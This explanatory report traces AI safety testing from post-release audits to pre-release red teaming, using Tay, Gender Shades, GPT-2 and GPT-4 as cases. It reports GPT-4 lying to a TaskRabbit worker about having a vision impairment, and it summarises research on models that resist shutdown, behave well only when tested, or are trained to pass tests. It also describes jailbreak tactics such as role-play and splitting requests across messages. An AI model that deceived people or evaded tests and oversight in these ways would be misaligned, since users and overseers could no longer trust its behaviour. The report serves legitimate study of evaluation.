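# How AI safety testing moved from after release to before it, and whether it is yet a science

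## What is a safety evaluation, and what makes one proactive?

An AI safety evaluation is a planned test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do and what a determined user can make it do. People run these tests to help decide whether a model is safe to release to the public, which safeguards it needs, or whether to go on training it. Most of the models tested are large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and then produce text, computer code or actions on a computer in response to requests. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind.

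For years, most checking of AI products happened after release, when journalists, auditors and ordinary users found out what was wrong with them. Since about 2022, the companies that build the most capable models, along with nonprofit testers and government institutes, have also tested those models before release, often by deliberately attacking them. This looks like a move from reactive to proactive evaluation. In a reactive evaluation, someone checks a system after release, usually because something has gone wrong or they suspect it has. In a proactive evaluation, testers look for a possible harm before the system is in a position to cause it.

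The term "safety evaluation" doesn't itself favour either. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, count both risks of harm and harms that have already happened as its proper subject. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote, defines evaluations as systematic assessments "before or after deployment". (Deployment is another word for release, though the *International AI Safety Report* also applies it to a company's own use of its model.)

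### The life of a model

Developers build a general-purpose model in stages. They first collect and clean data. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model by showing it good answers, rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct, and penalising bad ones. They usually alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. Along the way they save copies of the model, known as checkpoints, and a tester can examine any of these long before the product is finished.

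| Stage | What the developer does | What a test at this stage can find |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Feeds the model a vast body of data | Early signs of an ability, visible in a checkpoint |
| Post-training | Teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests | The model's full abilities before safeguards go on; bad habits that the training has introduced |
| Internal use | Lets its own staff work with the model | Harmful actions inside the company; openings for misuse by staff |
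| Release | Opens the model, or a product that uses it, to outsiders | Just beforehand, whether the safeguards hold |
| Later updates | Retrains the model, adds tools, changes filters | Faults that came in with the change; problems that users have reported |

These stages overlap, and internal use can begin well before release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing just before release makes sense if most of the danger comes from malicious customers or mass adoption. But a powerful model can do damage earlier, because thieves can steal it from the company's servers and employees can misuse it. A test the week before launch is already late for these harms, even though it comes before release.

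Test results can also go out of date, because training a model further after testing a checkpoint may give it a new ability or make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, therefore treats model evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle."

The Code also applies to models, not to the systems that companies build with them. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access. A test of the model alone may overstate the danger to the public, because the product's filters would have stopped a harmful answer, or understate it, because web access lets the product do things the model alone can't. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting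 of scientists and officials, therefore asks evaluators to report which version they tested, in what environment, how they drew out the model's abilities and what they counted as success.

### Kinds of test

Much of the confusion over names comes from mixing up testers' methods with what they want to find out. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an association of AI developers, separates the two. Benchmarks and red teaming are methods, and a tester might use either to learn about the limits of a model's ability or the strength of its safeguards.

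A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a standard scoring method, so that anyone can compare models on it. GPQA, for example, is a set of graduate-level science questions, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly.

In **red teaming**, people or programs play the adversary and try to make a system fail. For example, a red teamer might pose as a novelist to coax a chatbot into explaining how to build a bomb. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six exercises run by companies and a hacker convention, and surveyed the research literature. They found no agreement on what red teaming is for, which version of a model the team should attack, who should be on the team or what should happen to the findings.

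A **capability evaluation** tests what a model can do when testers push it to do its best. For example, they might give it a practice server with a known weakness and see whether it can break in. Pushing the model in this way is called elicitation, and it includes careful prompts, extra software tools and sometimes further training. The Frontier Model Forum's brief places these tests after the model has learned to follow instructions but before the developer adds safeguards, because that is typically when the model is most capable. The Forum explains elsewhere that developers often name in advance the abilities they are looking for, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. A related design, the uplift study, measures people's performance instead of the model's. One group works on a task with the model, while a control group works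 with, say, only web search. The difference between their results is an estimate of how much the model helps.

A **propensity evaluation** tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice. The tester might set a task that the model can finish slowly with a permitted tool or quickly with a forbidden one, and count how often it picks the forbidden one. A model's abilities may not predict its tendencies. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with great skill in communication but little tendency to manipulate. In *PropensityBench* (2025), a model's general ability was a poor guide to how safely it behaved. Two OpenAI models of that year, o3 and o4-mini, made harmful choices in 2.2% and 7.8% of cases under standard conditions, but the researchers recorded rates of up to 59.3% when the scenarios put models under pressure.

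Tendencies also have to be scored differently from abilities. More ability generally means a better score, whereas a tendency can be too strong or too weak for the task. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes a method in which each task has a lower and an upper bound on some scale, such as willingness to take risks, and a model is likely to succeed when its position on that scale, θ, lies between them. Researchers estimate θ by maximum likelihood, which means finding the value that makes the observed successes and failures most probable. The work is new, and its first version covered four traits, including a preference for red or blue and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that capability has historically received most of the attention.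 For both ability and tendency, nearly all useful tests still measure what models do, because researchers can't yet read a model's internal workings well enough to judge its safety from them.

A **safeguard test** checks whether a protective measure works. Suppose a developer adds a filter to block requests about making pathogens. The tester rephrases such a request, splits it into harmless-looking pieces or translates it, and records what gets through. In its brief, the Forum advises developers to repeat such tests whenever they train the model further, give it a new tool or place it inside a larger product.

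An **audit** is a formal review of whether an organisation or a system meets a standard. An outside firm might check a developer's records to see whether the developer ran every test promised in its policy. Evaluations can supply part of the evidence, and Weidinger and colleagues note that auditors may also look at the company's governance and paperwork. Red teaming serves another purpose, and Feffer and colleagues cite a warning from earlier writers that people who mistake it for an audit may share less about the weaknesses they know of.

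### Timing, attack and repetition

When people call an evaluation proactive, they may mean that it came early, that the testers behaved like attackers, or that it followed a plan that others could repeat. Company announcements often combine these, but any one can be true without the others.

This report uses "proactive" to describe when a test takes place. A test can take place after a harm, before release or during training, and METR's argument about internal use shows that what counts as "early enough" depends on the harm in question.

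In adversarial testing, the tester tries to make a system fail, which can be done before or after release. The *Singapore Consensus* reports a large competition in which participants found over 60,000 ways around the safety guardrails of 19 AI systems that were already in production.

The remaining sense concerns method. Weidinger and colleagues distinguish exploratory evaluation, such as open-ended probing, from directed evaluation, in which the tester picks a risk, decides how to measure it, and judges the measurement against a standard of what is safe enough. Benchmarks are directed evaluations, designed so that others can repeat them. Red teaming is much less certain to be repeatable. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools can all change what the team finds. Exploration can still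 provide material for repeatable tests. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published 38,961 attacks from one of its early red-teaming exercises so that others could try them on their own models. A mature science requires at least repeatability, but whether a test is repeatable does not depend on how early it is run.

### A chatbot for medicines

Suppose a small company builds a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. It takes a model from a large developer, trains it a little further on pharmacy texts, and adds a chat window and a filter.

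In one version of the story, the company launches the chatbot without any safety testing. Three weeks later, a pharmacist reports that it told a parent to give a toddler the adult dose of paracetamol, and other complaints follow. The staff reproduce the error, write 200 questions about children's doses, correct the chatbot and retest it with the same questions. This testing is reactive because it came after the complaints, and the error did not come from an attack, since the parent had asked an honest question. But the 200 questions are as planned and repeatable as any benchmark.

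In the other version, the company starts earlier. During training, the staff test every checkpoint on 1,000 questions from pharmacists. They notice that one checkpoint has begun to answer questions about doses with guesses when the correct response is "I don't know", and they fix the training. This test is early and repeatable, but not adversarial. Shortly before launch, the company pays two pharmacists to spend two weeks trying to get dangerous advice from the chatbot. They pose as doctors, spread a bad request over several messages, and eventually get it to recommend a harmful combination of drugs. This test is also early, and it is adversarial, but it is hard to repeat because two other pharmacists would have tried other tricks and might have found a different flaw or none.

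How much any of these results should worry the company depends on how the system is used. A system that wrongly answers 2% of questions might be acceptable for film trivia but not for children's medicine doses. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that the same ability carries different weight in healthcare and in entertainment. The large developer may well have tested the bare model carefully, but that test can't settle the matter for the small company, because the large developer didn't know that frightened parents would be asking the questions.

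The careful company still needs its complaints line. Neither pharmacist thought of a parent who would give a child's weight in pounds when the chatbot assumes kilograms. When that complaint arrives, the staff correct the error and add the question to their 1,000 for the next update. The question is reactive for the version that made the mistake, but it tests the next version before release.

Engineers in other fields routinely work both to prevent accidents and to limit their damage. The *International AI Safety Report* lists among its methods the bowtie diagram, which places a harmful event in the middle, measures that might prevent it on one side and measures that limit the damage on the other. The *Singapore Consensus* compares field tests of AI with drug trials, which start small and controlled and expand in stages to reveal side effects. Checks after release can also find problems before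 they are widely known. The *Singapore Consensus* cites an analysis by Dai and colleagues of posts on a ChatGPT forum, which showed talk of emotional dependence rising sharply nearly six months before the mainstream press reported on the problem.

A rise in testing before release doesn't by itself show that checking afterwards has declined, and someone may have tested a model before release even if a user's complaint later starts a scandal. To tell whether testing before release has replaced later checking or grown alongside it, we need to know who tested which models and when, and what users and journalists kept finding after release.

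## How were AI systems checked before release testing became normal?

Between 2016 and 2021, the best-known faults in AI products were found after release, usually by someone outside the company. Developers tested their products before release, but much of that testing was meant to find out whether a product worked and whether people liked it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay had been through tests of this kind.

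### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to entertain 18- to 24-year-olds in the United States, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company's research arm and its Bing search unit developed it, Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Tay based its replies on its exchanges with Twitter users. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how internet trolls deliberately tweeted offensive phrases at the bot until it produced offensive tweets of its own. Microsoft switched Tay off within 24 hours, by which time it was denying the Holocaust, according to the BBC's *Tay* (2016). Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised two days after the launch.

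Lee's apology, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, also describes how Microsoft prepared Tay for release. The company built in a lot of filtering, ran user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot "under a variety of conditions". The stated purpose of the stress tests was to make talking to Tay a positive experience. Microsoft also had a successful example to follow in XiaoIce, a chatbot that some 40 million people were using in China.

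Microsoft tested Tay before release, and the tests gave it confidence. But pleasant chats with volunteers are weak evidence about what a crowd of strangers will do when they want the bot to misbehave, especially if the bot picks up their language. XiaoIce's record was also weak evidence, because it came from another country with a different online culture.

### Gender Shades

Anyone reading Twitter could see what was wrong with Tay, but other faults only show up when someone counts errors by group over many people. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) did this in *Gender Shades*, an audit of three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. According to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, the project began as Joy Buolamwini's master's thesis at MIT, after she had struggled to get face detection systems to work on her own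 face.

Buolamwini and Gebru examined two sets of faces that researchers already used for testing, and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. A product could score well on either set while often failing on people with darker skin, so they built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women members, and the countries gave a wide range of skin colour. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a standard six-point scale, which the researchers divided into three lighter and three darker types. In April and May 2017 they used the portraits to test products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

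| Share of faces labelled wrongly, 2017 | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

A company might have advertised the figures in the top row, but they don't show how unevenly the errors were distributed. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set but accounted for well over half of each product's errors.

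Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether the gap arose because the African portraits were worse photographs. They looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were of good and consistent quality and the members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's product made no mistakes there on men or on lighter-skinned women, but it mislabelled 23.8% of darker-skinned women, so photo quality couldn't account for the whole gap. The researchers expected higher error rates on everyday pictures, because the portraits had good light and showed people facing the camera.

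The researchers sent the paper to the companies in December 2017 and published it in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 to see what the publicity had achieved. All three companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about six months. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups had shrunk from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from about 34 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM.

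Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit hadn't named. Amazon's product mislabelled 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's mislabelled 22.5%, while neither made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men. This suggests that being named pushed the original three companies to act, but it isn't proof. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The original three might also have tuned their products to this type of portrait. The researchers hadn't given them the face set, but the published paper contained enough information to rebuild it.

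IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM counted only the answers that its product gave with more than 99% confidence. A company that tests itself can choose a scoring rule like this and get a much better number from the same kind of test.

The repairs were also narrow. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined 189 algorithms for face recognition, a related task in which software decides whether two pictures show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones. In June 2020, during the US protests over racial justice, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the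 police until there was a federal law. The audit was part of the background to these decisions, along with the protests and several years of campaigning by civil rights groups.

### Checks during development

An audit like *Gender Shades* can only start once there is a product to test, and by then its mistakes may already have harmed people. Around 2019, several researchers proposed ways for developers to look for such problems themselves. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that a developer publishes with a model. It describes what the model is for, which uses it doesn't suit, how the developer tested it and how well it performed for different groups of people.

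A card for one of the face products would have contained something like the table above. In 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru found no accuracy figures on existing benchmarks in any of the three companies' documentation, and the terms of use for Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. To fill in a card honestly, a developer has to measure accuracy separately for each group, and may see the problem before a customer does. The developer can still put a bad product on sale after writing a card.

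Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of them at Google, went further in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. They proposed that a dedicated team of employees should audit a product while colleagues were still developing it. They called the procedure SMACTR, after its five stages:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the product is for, whom it might affect and which of the company's stated ethical principles apply.
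2. **Mapping.** They work out who is building the product and who has a say in it. They also list what could go wrong, drawing on published research and interviews with the engineers.
3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the records of how the team built the product, including descriptions of the data and any model cards.
4. **Testing.** They try out the product against the principles from the first stage, for instance by comparing its errors across groups.
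5. **Reflection.** They weigh the results against what the company said it expected, and recommend repairs, a launch or the end of the project.

Each stage produces documents, and together these form the audit report. Much of this came from older industries. Aerospace engineers use failure modes and effects analysis, in which they list the ways a design could fail and decide how to prevent each one. Medical device makers must keep a file that records every stage of a product's design. Raji and colleagues knew of no one who had applied failure analysis to the ethical risks of a large AI product. They warned that the work would be "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", quite unlike the usual pace of AI development.

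Employees can see training data and half-finished models that companies keep from outsiders as trade secrets, and they can raise a problem while it is still easy to fix. But they also report to the company whose product they are judging, and they judge it by principles the company wrote. Raji and colleagues acknowledged that critics found such principles vague, and that outside experts are less influenced by a company's internal concerns. They therefore proposed internal audits as an addition to outside ones, and outside auditors could use the documents the employees produced.

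### The staged release of GPT-2

A developer can also reduce risk by withholding a model. The first prominent case with a language model was GPT-2, an early predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The company announced the model on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, but withheld the full version. It released four sizes over the next nine months. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it adjusts as it learns, and the larger versions generally wrote more coherent text.

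| 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code |
| May | 355 million | Began sharing the two larger versions with selected partners |
| August | 774 million | Published early findings and a model agreement for sharing with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published the full version and a final report |

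OpenAI initially gave the sizes of the three smaller GPT-2 models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. It released the full version on 5 November (Synced, *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model*, 2019). Solaiman and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, later described the whole nine months from announcement to full release as a staged release. But the original announcement didn't use that term and promised only a further public discussion after six months. MIT Technology Review described the switch to a staged release in May as a change of stance.

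OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It called its decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It admitted that other researchers could build the same thing, so it expected to gain time at most.

Academics who worked on language reacted largely negatively to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, according to Howard (2019) in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except publicity. Others objected that nobody could check the results. In tweets collected by Packt Hub, the researcher Anima Anandkumar told OpenAI that it was doing the "opposite of open", and Mark Riedl said that withholding the model inflated its importance and prevented replication. *OpenAI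 Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, supported the decision, arguing that AI research could not go on safely unless researchers considered how people might misuse what they released.

OpenAI and its partners used the delay to test GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of 10. OpenAI reported in November that the 355-million-parameter version, released in May, scored 6.07, the 774-million version, released in August, scored 6.72, and the full version scored 6.91. The company cited the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. But by the same scores, most of the gain in credibility over the May version had already come with the August release.

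A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on four kinds of extremist writing, including white supremacist and jihadist texts, and got it to generate propaganda for each. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of GPT-2's text, but in August the company had estimated that a detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate in real use.

OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse and found the results more reassuring. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse but almost nobody planning it, and the talk died down after the first wave of press coverage. They acknowledged that they couldn't see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. OpenAI concluded that there was "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the full model.

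It is hard to say whether the delay did any good, since the low level of misuse could mean either that caution worked or that the model was never very dangerous. Other groups were also catching up, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five that had replicated GPT-2. That month two researchers at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. A student in Munich had planned to do the same but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. By November OpenAI no longer treated secrecy as a workable defence. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that weighing harms against benefits before publication had proved difficult, and called for agreed ways to make such decisions. In August OpenAI had said that a partner's findings or malicious use might change its plans, but it did not specify what level of either would make it stop.

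Other developers also adopted staged release. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, for example, held back the larger versions of GROVER, a model that writes news articles. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommended staged release years later, but it also describes a case where the approach failed. In 2022, Stability AI at first offered its image generator only through a hosted service, and someone leaked the model after 12 days.

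### Was this a reactive era?

The label fits in that outsiders found many of the best-known problems after release, but this was largely because their access was limited. Raji and colleagues point out that outside auditors could send inputs to a product and see the outputs, but companies seldom showed them anything more. Even the *Gender Shades* audit used the ordinary customer services, although the published paper lists Timnit Gebru as a researcher at Microsoft, one of the companies it examined.

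Testing after release was also partly a choice. An auditor who tests what customers buy doesn't need the company's permission and can publish embarrassing results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, recommended outside audits during staged releases, but noted that auditors might fear losing their access if they published unflattering results. It suggested that a neutral board decide who got early access.

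Planned testing was also well established by then. Raji and colleagues note that engineers already had methods for checking AI software before and during use, although these mostly covered reliability and left out effects on society. NIST tested nine algorithms for guessing gender and reported in 2015 that all of them did worse on women's faces. It also looked at ethnicity, using country of origin as a stand-in, but none of the ten places in its sample was in Africa or the Caribbean. Because of that sample, NIST missed the result that the *Gender Shades* audit found two years later.

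Some researchers were attacking AI systems in advance, too. Szegedy and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. To make one, an attacker can calculate how changing each pixel would affect the model's error, then change every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy did this to a photograph of a panda, and the classifier labelled the result a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. No public scandal prompted this work. But the researchers were mostly studying weaknesses in a technique, using research models, and their results didn't inform decisions about whether to release a particular product.

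GPT-2 was checked both before and after release. OpenAI's partners tested the larger versions before the public had them, while OpenAI watched what people did with the smaller ones. Its monitoring of forums after the release of the 124-million-parameter version also provided evidence for the next version before that was released. But none of the four partners' projects was a general attempt to break the model, of the kind developers began commissioning for their language models in 2022.

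## When did adversarial testing move ahead of release?

Developers began attacking their own language models on a large scale in 2022. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August, then tested and adjusted it with help from more than 50 outside experts until its release in March 2023. In November 2024, the British and American governments' AI safety institutes published results from their first joint pre-release test of a model.

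### Machines and crowds as attackers

In its apology for Tay, Microsoft admitted a "critical oversight" about one kind of attack. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) starts from that admission. Researchers had mostly relied on people to write test questions, which was expensive and limited the tests to what the writers could think of. Perez and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind and New York University, had a language model write the questions instead.

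They tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, in three steps:

1. They gave another copy of Gopher the words "List of questions to ask someone" and let it continue the list until they had 500,000 different questions.
2. The chatbot answered every question.
3. A smaller model estimated how likely each reply was to be offensive. The researchers had trained it on conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots.

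The smaller model marked 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7%, as offensive. Only about 2.3% of the questions were offensive themselves, compared with 36% in a set that paid human attackers had written for an earlier study. The automated method was therefore good at finding failures that an ordinary user might run into by accident.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to make the questioner more aggressive. If r is the estimated probability that a reply is offensive, the questioner's reward was −log(1 − r), which rises steeply as r approaches 1. A penalty weighted by α kept the questioner from drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. At α = 0.3, the weakest penalty they tried, more than 40% of the chatbot's replies were offensive. But 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the questioner kept producing variations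 of "If you were invisible, what would you do?" A high failure rate in a test like this can therefore come from one fault found thousands of times as well as from many different faults. At α = 0.4, the questions were about as difficult and as varied as the human ones.

Similar methods got the chatbot to recite private data from its training text and to give out hospital phone numbers as its own. The offensiveness figures all depend on the scoring model, though, and leave out any insults it missed. Perez and colleagues recommended their method to supplement manual testing.

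*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and asked them to "make the AI behave badly" in conversation. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The researchers also used the workers' choices to train a preference model that scores replies for harmlessness.

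The workers made the 38,961 attacks that Anthropic later published. They attacked models of 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, in four versions, without knowing which one they were talking to.

| Version | How it worked | What the attacks showed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Saw one sample conversation before starting | Larger models were no harder to attack |
| Prompted | Saw 14 samples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour | Not significantly harder to attack than the plain version |
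| Rejection sampling | Wrote 16 replies, of which the preference model kept the two least harmful | The hardest to attack at every size, but tended to be evasive |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Learned to write replies that the preference model scored highly | Larger models were harder to attack |

The result for the prompted version is a good argument for testing with live attackers. Anthropic had previously tested this kind of prompting with fixed sets of questions and found that it worked well as a safety measure, but people who could change their approach during a conversation found that it made little difference.

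The preference model that scored the replies had also shaped the two best-performing versions, so its scores weren't an independent measure of them, although the workers' own ratings were a separate check. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, so the results depended on a smaller group than the size of the crowd suggests. The researchers also didn't know what expertise the workers had. A crowdworker can tell when a chatbot is being abusive, but probably not whether its instructions for making a nerve agent would work.

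Both of these were research papers, and neither set a failure rate that would keep a model off the market.

### GPT-4 before its release

OpenAI chose specialists to attack GPT-4, as it had for its image generator, DALL·E 2. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, the company began recruiting them in August 2022, the month it finished training the model. They came from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, biological risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI picked these areas partly because earlier models had caused problems in them and partly because users were interested in them.

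The experts worked with several versions of the model. One, which OpenAI called GPT-4-early, could follow instructions but had minimal safeguards, so it gave a better idea of what the model could do. Others had safeguards that were still in development. OpenAI changed the model in response to the experts' findings and then ran more rounds of testing. It also built automated tests for hate speech and for advice on self-harm and crime, to compare checkpoints quickly. On 10 March 2023, four days before the release, OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version.

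| Area | What the experts found |
|---|---|
| Nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons | Research was quicker than with a search engine, by several hours in some cases. Many answers were vague, impractical or wrong, and the experts couldn't get the model to design new biochemical substances |
| Breaking into computers | The model could explain some weaknesses in short pieces of code, but was poor at writing programs to exploit them |
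| Phishing | With background on the target, it drafted realistic emails. It struggled to list targets |
| Disinformation | It could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor |
| Buying chemicals | With search and purchasing tools, it found substitutes for a leukaemia drug that a customer could buy |

In the chemistry test, the expert also ordered one of the compounds. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address but then delivered the compound to the expert's home. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the supplier had known that the buyer worked at a university or had made a mistake.

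OpenAI used these findings in training the model to refuse harmful requests. When one tester posed as a member of a gun rights forum and asked where to buy unlicensed guns online, GPT-4-early began to list websites, while the launch version declined. OpenAI's product page, *GPT-4*, reports that in the company's internal tests the launch model was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for forbidden content. However, the system card says the safeguards "remain brittle in some cases".

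The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, examined a more speculative danger, that GPT-4 could survive and spread without human help. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and hand work to copies of itself. The researchers then investigated whether this program could use a rented server and a small amount of money to earn more, set up further copies and protect itself. They broke the problem into smaller tasks, such as running a phishing attack on a particular person, installing a language model on a new server and hiding traces of its activity. ARC found that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own.

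In one famous episode, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it was a person with a vision impairment.

The system card's account ends with the worker supplying the answer, but ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* gives more detail. The researchers had told the model to hire a person and given it a false name and a TaskRabbit account. The model had no working browser, so a researcher clicked and typed for it. When it got stuck on a CAPTCHA, the researcher replaced its next step with a hint that the worker could solve such puzzles. The model came up with the lie about eyesight itself. By the time it submitted the worker's answer, the puzzle had expired. The episode is good evidence that GPT-4 could make up a lie to get a task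 done, but not that it could have carried out the plan alone.

OpenAI was fairly open about the limits of this testing. ARC couldn't train the model further on its tasks, which might have brought out more ability. It also never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version, with that further training, before anyone could judge the released model reliably. The experts mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries and a lot of formal education, and OpenAI thought this had probably influenced which risks they noticed. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company thanked the experts by name and said that taking part did not mean they endorsed its plans for release.

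ARC's evaluation team later stopped helping models that got stuck during its tests. It described this stricter method in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), which ARC Evals presented as a pilot study and its first public report on such tests.

### The case for testing dangerous capabilities

Two months after GPT-4's release, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities and policy groups published a general argument for this kind of work. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that large models keep turning out to have abilities their developers didn't plan or foresee. A developer could therefore unintentionally build a model that is good at hacking or designing weapons, and wouldn't know unless somebody checked.

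The 2023 paper "Model evaluation for extreme risks" focused on harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Few tests at the time addressed harm that large. Most measured properties such as bias, truthfulness and offensive language.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed two kinds of evaluation. The first would test for dangerous capabilities in nine areas, including cyberattacks, deception, manipulation, help with weapons, and the ability to copy itself to other computers. The second would test alignment, meaning whether the model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully, for instance by resisting shutdown or pursuing goals nobody gave it.

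Under a simple rule, developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, either through criminal use or because the model itself pursued the wrong goals. They should then release it only with very strong protection against misuse and very strong evidence that it will behave as intended. This puts the burden of proof on the developer and makes capability testing the natural first step, because a model that can't do much harm needs less proof of good behaviour.

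Shevlane and colleagues also wanted testing to start well before release. Developers would test smaller models first and use the results to forecast what the next large one might do. They would test again at regular intervals during training, and delay or pause it if the results were worrying enough. They would test the finished model before release, possibly for a minimum period set by regulators, and then give the public access gradually. Tests might be needed even before a company's own programmers used the model, since it could insert hidden flaws into their code. When this was proposed in 2023, most developers were doing far less.

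Much of the paper is about what could go wrong with the plan, and some of these problems are hard to fix:

- **Hidden abilities.** GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had been available for many months before researchers showed that asking it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance. Any test from before that discovery would have underrated it.
- **Deception.** A model that can tell when it is under test could behave well for the test alone.
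- **Training to the test.** A developer could train a model to pass the known tests without making it any safer. Shevlane and colleagues compared this with Volkswagen, whose cars cheated on emissions tests. They suggested that evaluators keep some tests secret.
- **Side effects.** Test questions and methods for drawing out dangerous abilities could help people who want those abilities. News of a strong result could also lead a competitor to rush its own launch.

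They expected alignment to be much harder to test than capability. A chatbot's statement that it doesn't mind being switched off is weak evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown. They thought evaluators would eventually have to examine a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour, and called evaluation necessary but not sufficient.

The paper recommended delaying or restricting a model after "sufficiently concerning" results, but it didn't specify which results would qualify.

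### From test results to thresholds

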